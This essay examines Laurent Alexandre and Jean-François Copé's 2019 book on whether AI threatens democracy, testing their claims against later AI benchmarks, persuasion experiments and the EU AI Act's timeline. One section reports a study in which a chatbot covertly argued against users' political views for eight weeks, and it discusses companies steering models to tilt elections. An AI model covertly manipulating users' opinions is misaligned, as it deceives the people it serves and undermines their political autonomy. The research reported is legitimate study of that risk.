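# Jean-François Copé and Laurent Alexandre on AI and democracy: where the politician and the technologist agree and differ

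## The 2019 book and its two authors

*L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* (*Will AI also kill democracy?*) is a 150-page French book on artificial intelligence and politics. Its authors are Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon who became an entrepreneur and commentator, and Jean-François Copé, a conservative politician and former minister. The Paris publisher JC Lattès published it on 30 January 2019.

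The book consists of two texts. Alexandre gives a warning in the first, and Copé replies in the second. Alexandre does not respond to Copé's reply, so the "dialogue" between them is a single exchange.

### The warning and the reply

Alexandre writes about the loss of democratic control. According to the publisher's summary, the internet was expected to become the main instrument for promoting democracy but has become a major tool of disinformation and police control that helps the most authoritarian regimes. In this account, a handful of actors now hold all the power: Washington and the GAFA (French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) on the American side, and the Communist Party and the BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi) on the Chinese side. A new kind of economy is about to change the ranking of nations, Europe is in danger, and France is not reacting. Alexandre holds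 the politicians responsible.

He calls that economy cognitive capitalism, meaning one in which wealth comes from knowledge, data and AI. He explained how it threatens democracy in *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*, an article for *The Progressive Post*, the magazine of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. The article is a fair guide to what he was arguing around the time of the book. FEPS's own list, *Laurent Alexandre*, dates it to 19 May 2019, less than four months after the book, and the author's note beside the French version, Alexandre (2019), presents the book as his latest.

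In the article, Alexandre argues that companies build AI almost entirely from personal data about how people behave. The large platforms hold a great deal of it, and so does the Chinese state, which watches its citizens closely. He says this advantage creates monopolies, which concentrate wealth, and that the resulting inequality leads to populism. In his account, AI also favours people with strong conceptual intelligence, because they can manage the complex world it produces, and this feeds resentment of elites and experts. He writes that only brilliant politicians could regulate such a technology, yet populists want to cut the pay of ministers and senior officials. The technology companies then hire the most able people, leaving democracy with weaker defenders. Alexandre gives no figures for any of these steps. Some are plausible, but he does not show that one causes the next.

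Copé answers what the publisher calls Alexandre's "worries and anathemas". His thesis, as JC Lattès reports it, is that politics must become more important than ever. People have acquired a "demiurgic" power over nature and over themselves, a power like that of a god who makes worlds, and politics has to regulate it and so decide the future of humanity. Copé wants precise initiatives at every level, and the summary lists where:

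- genetic manipulation;
- embryo selection, which means choosing, among embryos made by IVF, the one to implant on the basis of its genes;
- AI;
- the "fusion" of neuron and transistor, in other words brain–computer interfaces, devices that link nerve cells to electronics.

The summary ends on a slogan: we must save politics in order to save man.

Three of those four items concern changes to the human body, which is surprising in a book with democracy in its title. Alexandre's article also opens with AI that will decode brains, sequence DNA and make possible "babies à la carte", before it discusses voters or parties. Both men therefore treat AI and biotechnology as part of the same political problem. In the summary, they differ in their view of politicians. Alexandre accuses them of having failed, while Copé, who has spent his working life among them, wants to give them a larger task.

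### Laurent Alexandre

Alexandre trained as a urological surgeon but did not operate for long. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he went from medicine to Sciences Po, then to an MBA at the business school HEC, and finally to ENA, the École nationale d'administration, which trained France's senior civil servants until the end of 2021. He co-founded Doctissimo instead of entering the civil service. The website, modelled on an American medical site, let people look up health information and discuss their worries. It became one of the most visited sites in France, and he sold it in 2008 for €139 million, according to Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*. He received half of the money.

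In 2010 Alexandre bought DNAvision, a Belgian DNA-sequencing company, and in 2013 a share of the newspaper *La Tribune*, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). Technologist reports that he has holdings in about 15 European and American companies, in fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. He wrote a column for the weekly *L'Express* and several books, including *La Mort de la mort* (The Death of Death, 2011), on medical technology, and *La Guerre des intelligences* (The War of Intelligences, 2017), on human intelligence in the age of AI. By January 2019 he was much better known than Copé as a writer on technology. Two short notices, European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* and the author's note in The Progressive Post, even introduce the 2019 book as his alone, without mentioning Copé.

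"Technologist" is a loose description of Alexandre, who is a commentator with investments in technology. Profiles call him a surgeon, a neurobiologist, a futurologist or a specialist in technological revolutions, but none mentions any research in AI. Institut Aspen France's *Laurent Alexandre* describes him as interested for some years in AI and its future effects on daily life and education.

The French medical journal *Hegel* reviewed Alexandre's *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018) and found solid material on how human intelligence developed, along with "very personal" ideas about the future that rest on hypotheses. Olivier Jehin was more critical in his Agence Europe review of the edition that Alexandre revised after ChatGPT arrived. He complained of arguments that look scientific but often rest on insufficient or inadequate data, and gave the passages on climate change and the history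 of violence as examples. He still agreed with Alexandre that Europe is far behind in new technologies. Alexandre may well be right on a given point about AI, but his word alone is weak evidence for it.

#### Transhumanist

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present limits. French publications differ on how closely they link Alexandre to it. European Scientist describes him as "interested in" the movement, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien describes him as "close to" it. Le Quotidien du Médecin calls him a transhumanist in the headline of an article that quotes the geneticist Axel Kahn. Kahn described him as an ardent champion of transhumanism who praised it in nearly an article a week. In April 2018 Kahn and 20 other researchers signed a piece in *Le Monde* against Alexandre's statements on the heritability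 of intelligence.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between predicting something and wanting it, since a person could expect a change and dread it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that Alexandre has no doubt that technology will lead to embryo selection, "positive" eugenics (the attempt to spread desired traits), and stronger brains and bodies. He has also told audiences that people will live for a thousand years, and a recording of that talk drew more than a million views.

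Alexandre mostly does not dread a transhumanist future. In a debate in June 2018, the biologist Jacques Testart, a pioneer of IVF in France, told him that eugenics was another word for transhumanism. According to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), Alexandre did not deny the connection, but replied that IVF can serve medicine or augmentation and that the two need to be kept apart. Jehin's reading is the most useful, since it comes from a critic and covers a whole book. It finds that Alexandre generally favours transhumanism but criticises some of its more extreme forms. The label "transhumanist" fits him with that reservation. He also bought a DNA-sequencing company, which gives him a commercial interest in part of the future he describes.

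#### Alarmist

Alexandre's language is alarming. In the 2019 article he says that the owners of AI are carrying out "an invisible and rampant coup d'état", and that democrats are racing to save a system that technology has already hacked. He has kept this tone since. In Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle* he warns that Europe is letting others get ahead of it in AI, with grave consequences for future generations. In 21News' *Laurent Alexandre* he says that he and a co-author are "in panic" because universities do not prepare students for the shock of AI.

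In most of these texts, Alexandre's main fear is that American companies and the Chinese state will own AI, that Europe will not, and that European leaders do not understand what is happening. He had already taken this harsh view of Europe in an interview about geopolitics, *Interview of Laurent Alexandre* (Miailhe, 2018). The later edition of *La Guerre des intelligences* mentions a conscious AI that might one day enslave or destroy humanity, but only as a distant variant of one of three scenarios. He can be enthusiastic about the technology and alarmed about the politics without contradicting himself, because he wants Europe to have more AI, and sooner.

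### Jean-François Copé

Copé, born in 1964, has made his career in government, parliament and local office. After Sciences Po and ENA, he worked at the Caisse des Dépôts et Consignations, the French state's investment institution, and in 1995 he became mayor of Meaux, east of Paris. He was government spokesman under President Jacques Chirac from 2002, then minister delegate for the interior, and minister for the budget until 2007. He then led the deputies of the UMP, the main party of the French right at the time and the forerunner of Les Républicains. He became the party's secretary-general in 2010 and was its president from November 2012 to 2014.

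Copé gave up his seat in the National Assembly in 2017, when a new law stopped deputies from also serving as mayors, and stayed on as mayor of Meaux. When the book came out, he was also a business lawyer and was in neither parliament nor government. He was still mayor in November 2026, as AgoraVox's *Le bon sens de Jean-François Copé* (2026) notes.

Both authors studied at ENA, which makes the contrast between politician and technologist less sharp. Alexandre accuses the political class, but he attended the school that trained much of it. It is unclear whether the two were classmates. Copé left in 1989, and Alexandre went there after studying medicine and attending two other schools. Their time there may have overlapped, but profiles of Alexandre don't give his dates.

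The record of Copé's thinking on AI is very thin. Reviews, extracts and joint interviews from the weeks around publication are hard to find, and the account of his text rests on four sentences in the publisher's summary. They give his thesis and list his subjects, but include none of his "precise initiatives", such as laws he would pass or bodies he would set up. The summary's wording may not be Copé's either. Alexandre uses "demiurgic" about life-science engineers in *La Guerre des intelligences*, and whoever wrote the summary may have borrowed the word from him.

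Les Rencontres Économiques, in its profile *Jean-François Copé*, written for a conference at which he spoke, says he has a "particular interest" in AI and cites the 2019 book as evidence. In 2026, Copé published *Quand les populistes trahissent le peuple* (When populists betray the people). *Why Cope Discredits Himself by Insulting Populists*, a summary that year on the news aggregator Ground News of a hostile article in the magazine *Causeur*, says he fears AI more than the "Islamization" of France. Because this is an opponent's paraphrase and omits Copé's reasons, it suggests only that AI still worried him seven years after the book.

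### France at the start of 2019

The book appeared during the yellow vest protests, which began in November 2018 against a rise in fuel tax and grew into a revolt against the government and elites in general. Alexandre made the protests part of his theory, writing that schools push children towards the jobs AI most endangers and so guarantee future yellow vests. The government responded to the protests with a "great national debate" in which 1.5 million people took part. It turned to AI companies that specialise in processing text to sort the written contributions, as the Institut Montaigne's *Great National Debate* (2019) describes.

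The French government was already working on AI policy by then. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani to prepare a national strategy, and Villani's mission ran from September 2017 to March 2018. France put €1.5 billion into the resulting plan. At a meeting at the Assemblée nationale, a speaker compared this with an estimated $13.5 billion that the Chinese government was investing over three years. The speaker added that the French figure covered only additional spending under the strategy, not existing research, so the true gap was smaller than the difference between the two figures. Still, some officials agreed with Alexandre that Europe was falling behind.

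Others also shared his worry about democracy. On 13 February 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the power of algorithms to manipulate people. Two weeks later the French justice minister, Nicole Belloubet, cited it in a speech at a conference in Helsinki and warned of attempts to distort the way citizens form their political opinions (Ministère de la Justice, 2019).

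Other specialists thought the excitement was overblown. Luc Julia, one of the inventors of Apple's voice assistant Siri and then head of an AI laboratory at Samsung, published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (Artificial intelligence does not exist) the same month. Colombain (2019), in *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia*, presented the book on French public radio five days before Alexandre and Copé's came out, along with Julia's prediction that the self-driving car would never exist. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so Julia was a worse forecaster than Alexandre on this point, although he had built AI systems and Alexandre had not.

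All of them were writing about AI before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In January 2019, AI meant, for most people, software that recognised faces and speech, ranked search results and chose what appeared on a social network. The AI that people used every day did run on records of their clicks and purchases, which helps to explain why Alexandre put behavioural data, and the companies that collect them, at the centre of his theory. Chatbots learn mostly from written text and computer code, much of it freely available on the web, so that part of his premise has held up less well than his expectation of a major change.

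## The speed of AI and the threat to elections

Alexandre thinks AI changes society faster than parliaments can respond and gives its owners a way to steer voters. He makes both claims in a spring 2019 article for The Progressive Post. In the French original, *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie*, Alexandre (2019) calls AI a "cluster bomb" for liberal democracy.

### Alexandre's argument

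The article is a string of short claims about AI, and Alexandre does not arrange them as a proof. Those that concern elections fit together as follows:

1. AI "accelerates history". It delivers many shocks at once, and the slow procedures that produce political consensus and law cannot follow or regulate them.
2. AI allows the technology companies, their clients and the intelligence agencies to understand, influence and manipulate people's minds. It also makes radically new forms of voter manipulation possible.
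3. Democracy needs voters who judge for themselves and laws that keep up with events.
4. Technology and democracy therefore become contradictory, unless the political class changes.

Alexandre never says outright what democracy needs, but he implies that it needs free will, liberty and autonomy when he writes that AI calls them into question and opens the door to a "neurotechnological totalitarian state". The English translation of his conclusion is clumsy and easy to misread. In the French, he writes that technology and democracy become contradictory "faute d'une classe politique adaptée aux enjeux", for lack of a political class equal to the task. So he thinks better leaders could reconcile AI and democracy, and that the two are not incompatible in principle.

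Alexandre also writes that the violence and speed of the changes have overtaken the working class, which is now open to all kinds of political adventures, "even the most outlandish ones". In his view, fast technology both weakens the law and pushes voters towards parties that will govern badly.

He describes a race against the clock to save democracy, but says that saving it will take decades of work. If AI really outruns ordinary legislation, a change of elite that takes decades will come too late, and he proposes nothing for the years in between. He also gives no date or measure for the speed of AI, so his premise can only be tested loosely, by asking whether the technology has moved quickly since 2019 and whether politics has fallen behind.

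### Copé's reply

Copé does not seem to dispute how fast AI is advancing. JC Lattès, which published his book with Alexandre, advertises it as "two texts, two urgent warnings", so it marketed Copé's half as a warning too. According to the publisher's summary, Alexandre believes the "irresistible" progress of AI will upset everything, and the summary mentions no objection from Copé.

Copé and Alexandre disagree about what follows from the speed of AI. Alexandre thinks that today's politicians cannot keep up and that France needs different ones. Copé thinks that politics must become more important than ever. These views are compatible, since Alexandre could be right that politicians are too slow even if Copé is right that politics should matter more. To answer Alexandre on speed, Copé would have to show that parliaments can legislate faster or write laws that stay useful as the technology changes.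 The summary contains neither argument. Its account of Alexandre's text includes disinformation, but it contains nothing from Copé about elections or the manipulation of voters.

### How fast AI has moved

Luc Julia, the Siri co-inventor whose book came out the same month, was a sceptic. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, Julia (2019) blames "an immense misunderstanding" that goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field of research. The blurb offers a different view to readers who are afraid that nasty robots will take power.

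Julia's title is partly a claim about the word "intelligence", and he could be right about that without weakening Alexandre's argument much. Software can overwhelm a parliament or change a voter's mind without being intelligent in the human sense. Julia's scepticism matters more where he expected limits to AI, as with the self-driving car, and events since 2019 have contradicted most people who expected AI to stall.

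One measure of the pace is the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles that people can solve without special training but that were long very hard for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation released the third version in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every one of the test's environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

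Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Even the lowest of these scores is a very large rise in less than a year. By comparison, the EU took about three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law.

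Alexandre was right, then, about the speed of the technology, but his argument also requires society to change as quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that it will. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

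Alexandre and these three researchers all think institutions are slow. Alexandre believes this leaves democracy defenceless, while Kapoor and his co-authors argue that it also holds back AI's effects, which would give lawmakers more time than the test scores suggest. They want to use that time to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Their position is closer to Copé's thesis than to Alexandre's despair about politicians, but they give reasons that are missing from the summary of Copé's text.

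Their argument is weaker for persuasion than for, say, hospitals or courts. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before AI alters its work, but a company that wants its chatbot to favour a candidate only has to change the chatbot. The chatbot might still fail to persuade anyone, and researchers have now directly tested whether chatbots can.

### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade others competitively or for a living. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three that dealt with political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted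 a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The human side had considerable help. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI still beat every group, as the results from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

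| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

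The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of what it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and needed about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well. Participants could hardly tell whether the claims were true, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

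Alexandre feared a different mechanism. He thought AI would control voters because its owners hold data on their behaviour and can work out how their minds function. An AI that persuades by producing more claims than anyone can check doesn't need that data. His conclusion may still hold, because Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns all use the same few models, the companies that supply them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. But they also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer rivals.

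The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In an election, the effect would depend largely on how close to polling day the conversation took place and whether voters had several.

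#### Open and hidden persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them, whereas Alexandre wrote about manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. A chatbot that quietly works against its user's opinions for weeks is much closer to what Alexandre had in mind.

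Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built one. They divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
- another used an ordinary chatbot;
- the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

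Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

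That is the best evidence so far against Alexandre's claim about manipulation, but it has limits. The experiment covered only one policy, and the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. A chatbot that brought up politics itself or made up facts might have more effect, at a higher risk of discovery. A single percentage point can decide a close election, so a company whose chatbot reached most of the electorate would not need a large effect on each person, but the result still falls far short of mind control.

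Warnings seem to help against open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which a general warning gave participants some protection against an AI that then tried to change their views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of disclosure on 1,500 people in Britain, in which the chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers ran the test in the last week of July 2026, just before the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply, and found that people changed their views less if they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The content of the notice may matter a good deal, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which merely labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

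Alexandre's premise that AI takes away voters' autonomy does not account for these participants, who recovered some of theirs after reading a short text. Lawmakers can also require such a notice without understanding how the model works or replacing the political class.

### From experiments to elections

A team led by Lin also tested whether AI could change voters' support for real candidates, by having chatbots talk to voters before recent national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support in the American trials by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than campaigns usually expect from a video advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements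 in two experiments on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some campaigns experimented during the 2026 American midterms with AI that exchanges text messages with voters. The campaigns used it mostly to hear from more people than before, and sometimes to persuade them.

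There is no evidence that any of this has changed an election result. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI now beats the best human persuaders in experiments but argues that this ability has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy such a tool, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds none. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. One likely explanation for the gap is reach, since the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend a quarter of an hour on a policy question, and they acknowledge that such attention is difficult to get outside a paid survey.

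Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect roughly this pattern, in which a capability arrives fast but its effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it. Alexandre foresaw the capability in 2019, when AI could not yet hold a convincing conversation about politics, but he was wrong to write as though it had already affected voters.

### Copé in 2026

Copé returned to the health of French democracy in *Quand les populistes trahissent le peuple*, which Plon published on 9 April 2026. *Causeur* attacked him four days later in the column that claims he fears AI more than the "Islamization" of France. According to Ground News's summary, the columnist pairs this remark with Copé's comment on RTL radio that it was "too late" to ban the Islamic veil in public places, and uses both to accuse him of belonging to an elite that has given up protecting the country. Ground News rates the magazine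 "low factuality", which is another reason for caution about the remark's wording.

If the paraphrase is fair, Copé ranked AI above a subject that matters a great deal to many voters on the right, a stronger position than the "particular interest" his conference profile mentions. He might have been thinking of election manipulation, job losses or changes to the human body.

When Copé speaks about elections in his own words, he describes a political danger. AgoraVox quotes him as saying on the news channel BFMTV on 1 November 2026 that an "infernal trap" was closing on France between the far right and the far left. Alexandre would trace part of that trap to AI, through the inequality he blames for populism. Copé has written about both AI and populism, but he is not known to have connected them in that way.

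## The state, the technology companies and regulation

Alexandre bases his case against politicians on the claim that AI has moved power from democratic states to the companies that own the technology and to the Chinese government. Copé replies that politicians must regulate, which they can do only if states still have enough power.

### Alexandre on the loss of state power

In The Progressive Post, Alexandre describes cyberspace as "the first privatised territory". He writes that it belongs to the large technology companies and that this reduces the sovereignty of democratic states. He adds that taxation, competition law and patent law no longer work under cognitive capitalism, but he does not show how each has failed.

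Alexandre had said more about tax in June 2018, when Alain Bloëdt asked him in *GAFAM versus European Union* about a European plan to tax digital companies. Alexandre wanted the companies to pay, and said they avoided tax easily. But he thought the money would not solve the real problem, which was that Europe has no equivalent of these companies. In July 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on some of the revenue that large digital companies earn in the country, but the tax has not produced a French equivalent of Google.

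Alexandre's larger worry in that interview was dependence. He said Europe was trying to regulate foreign companies but had "no real power" to do it. He said the oil company Total had just entrusted its exploration to Google because it could not develop AI as good, and that Airbus relied on Google too. If Europeans consumed technology without producing it, he said, Europe would become a "digital colony" and lose its welfare state.

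In the 2019 article he writes that AI gives authoritarian regimes an economic and organisational advantage for the first time in modern history. He calls Chinese technological and political engineering "a brilliant success", and expects the long-term vision of such regimes to prove far superior to liberal democracy.

The article and the publisher's summary of Alexandre and Copé's book differ on who has gained power. In the article, companies take power from democratic states in general. In the summary, Washington and "its GAFA" hold power together, so the American state is among the winners and Europe is the loser. A country that fears companies needs to regulate them, while one that fears another state needs its own suppliers. Some French deputies now have the second concern. In 2026, one asked the economy minister in the Assemblée nationale which French or European systems the country could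 rely on if a foreign power "again" cut off its access to AI.

### Money and computing power

The spending figures support Alexandre's view of the companies. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That is roughly 4,000 times the extra €655 million for AI in France that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had announced that June (franceinfo, *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires*, 2026).

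That ratio exaggerates the gap. The $3 trillion is private money that the companies will spend over many years, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The €655 million is a single addition to public spending. A fairer comparison is the €109 billion pledge to build dozens of data centres in France, which Business AM's *L'IA, un enjeu majeur de l'élection présidentielle française de 2027* (2026) describes as part of President Macron's strategy. The American total is still about 25 times as large.

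Pledged investment also does not guarantee that data centres will be built. Environmentalists and local residents have opposed the French projects because they use water, electricity and farmland. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the €109 billion announcement with the findings of a November 2025 report by the Court of Auditors, France's public spending watchdog.

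The American government spends little on AI compared with the country's technology companies. At a committee hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a speaker put federal funding for civil AI research at several billion dollars a year, and Chinese funding, through the state and related bodies, at several tens of billions. But the American government can pass laws that bind American companies wherever they operate, which the French government cannot.

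The figures offer less support for Alexandre's claim about China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

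Alexandre expected data to decide the contest, and thought China's surveillance of its citizens gave it the best supply. But China is far behind in building the largest sites, which it should not be if he was right about data. Its shortage of chips has mattered more. The estimate counts against the idea that an authoritarian government has a built-in advantage in AI. It does not rule out a later Chinese lead, because it compares two sites rather than two countries, and China may well make more chips in time.

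### Copé's answer

Alexandre asks which companies and countries hold power. Copé, as the publisher summarises him, writes of "our" power over nature and ourselves, so he treats it as belonging to humanity as a whole. If it does, a parliament is an obvious place to decide how to use it. But if Google and the Chinese Communist Party hold it, a French parliament must first win some of it back, and the summary includes nothing from Copé on how to do that.

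The summary does not specify the initiatives Copé calls for, and he is not known to have named any in an interview. The French verb he uses, *réguler*, can mean to steer or keep in balance, whereas *réglementer* means to make rules. His thesis could therefore support strict laws, public investment or both.

Copé and Alexandre conflate three questions in their exchange: whether the state can regulate AI, whether it should, and who ought to govern. These need separate answers, since Alexandre could be right about one and wrong about the others.

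### Can the state regulate AI?

Alexandre told Nicolas Miailhe, in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*, that competition between businesses and between states makes it impossible to halt AI research, and that regulation is therefore "extremely complicated". When Elon Musk called for strict American rules, several Silicon Valley bosses immediately replied that this would let China get ahead. That is a serious objection to any rule that slows research in one country, because rival countries gain. It matters less for rules on how a bank or an employer may use AI, since these apply to everyone who sells in the same market.

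The EU's AI Act mostly contains rules of the latter kind, and is the best test so far of Copé's confidence in politics. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), dates from June 2024, and its provisions were to start applying in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. Meanwhile the technology kept changing:

| Date | The AI Act | AI |
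|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | OpenAI's GPT-3, which generates text, is less than a year old |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | Chatbots are already in wide use |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | The Chinese company DeepSeek has just released its R1 model |
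| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August to December 2026 | Transparency rules begin to apply, but most high-risk rules do not | GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The EU was slow enough for the technology to overtake this first draft, but lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations.

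The rules for "high-risk" systems, however, have been postponed. They cover AI in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2026). One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

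The delay supports Alexandre, since the high-risk rules will first apply more than six and a half years after they were proposed. The list of high-risk systems includes AI meant to influence how people vote. Companies will therefore not have to follow the rules for such systems until more than seven months after France begins voting for a president in April 2027, which is the danger he wrote about in 2019.

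Copé can draw some support from the same amendment. It took less than eight months to pass, and lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans began on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. From the same day, companies whose AI systems were on the market before August had to mark the systems' text, images, audio and video as artificial in a machine-readable form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against mistaking the amendment for a general pause.

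The law also applies to foreign companies that offer AI in the EU, though Alexandre thought Europe could not control them. Enforcing the law against Google is harder than passing it, but the EU can use access to its market as leverage. Parliament and governments also passed the law before the technical standards that companies needed to follow it were ready. Alexandre had asked in 2018 for people who understood technology, law and economics together, and the delay supports him on this point.

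### Should it?

Copé and Alexandre both want the state to act. In his 2019 article, Alexandre treats the lack of effective regulation as a danger to democracy, but in his interviews he objects to almost every rule Europe has made.

He told Bloëdt that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would hold back European companies more than American or Chinese ones, which had "an army of lawyers and lobbyists". In a later interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, apparently from early 2024, he extended the argument to the AI Act. He called it an "immense gift" to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, because Europe would hamper its own innovators while America stayed in the lead.

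This is compatible with his fear of the companies, since a rule can crush small companies without restraining large ones. But the high-risk rules cannot have caused the European lag he described, because they had not started to apply in 2024 and still have not. At most, companies may have invested less because they expected the rules. Alexandre's other explanations predate the Act and are more convincing. He says a young AI specialist at a French public research institute earns €3,500 a month after deductions, and that Google pays at least ten times as much. He puts French research and development at 2.2% of GDP, against 5% in South Korea and Israel, and Amazon's research budget at twenty times that of the CNRS, France's national research centre. He accepts, however, that the French start-up Mistral shows real potential.

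He mostly wants industrial policy from the state. In the interview with Miailhe, he complains that Europe has 28 separate sets of data law and calls for a large single market in which European companies can collect and use data on an industrial scale. He rejects protectionism and denies that the American companies won by cheating: "the giants are excelling and we're lousy". A looser data market would give European companies more of the personal data that he says can be used to manipulate voters, and he does not explain why they would treat those voters better than American companies would.

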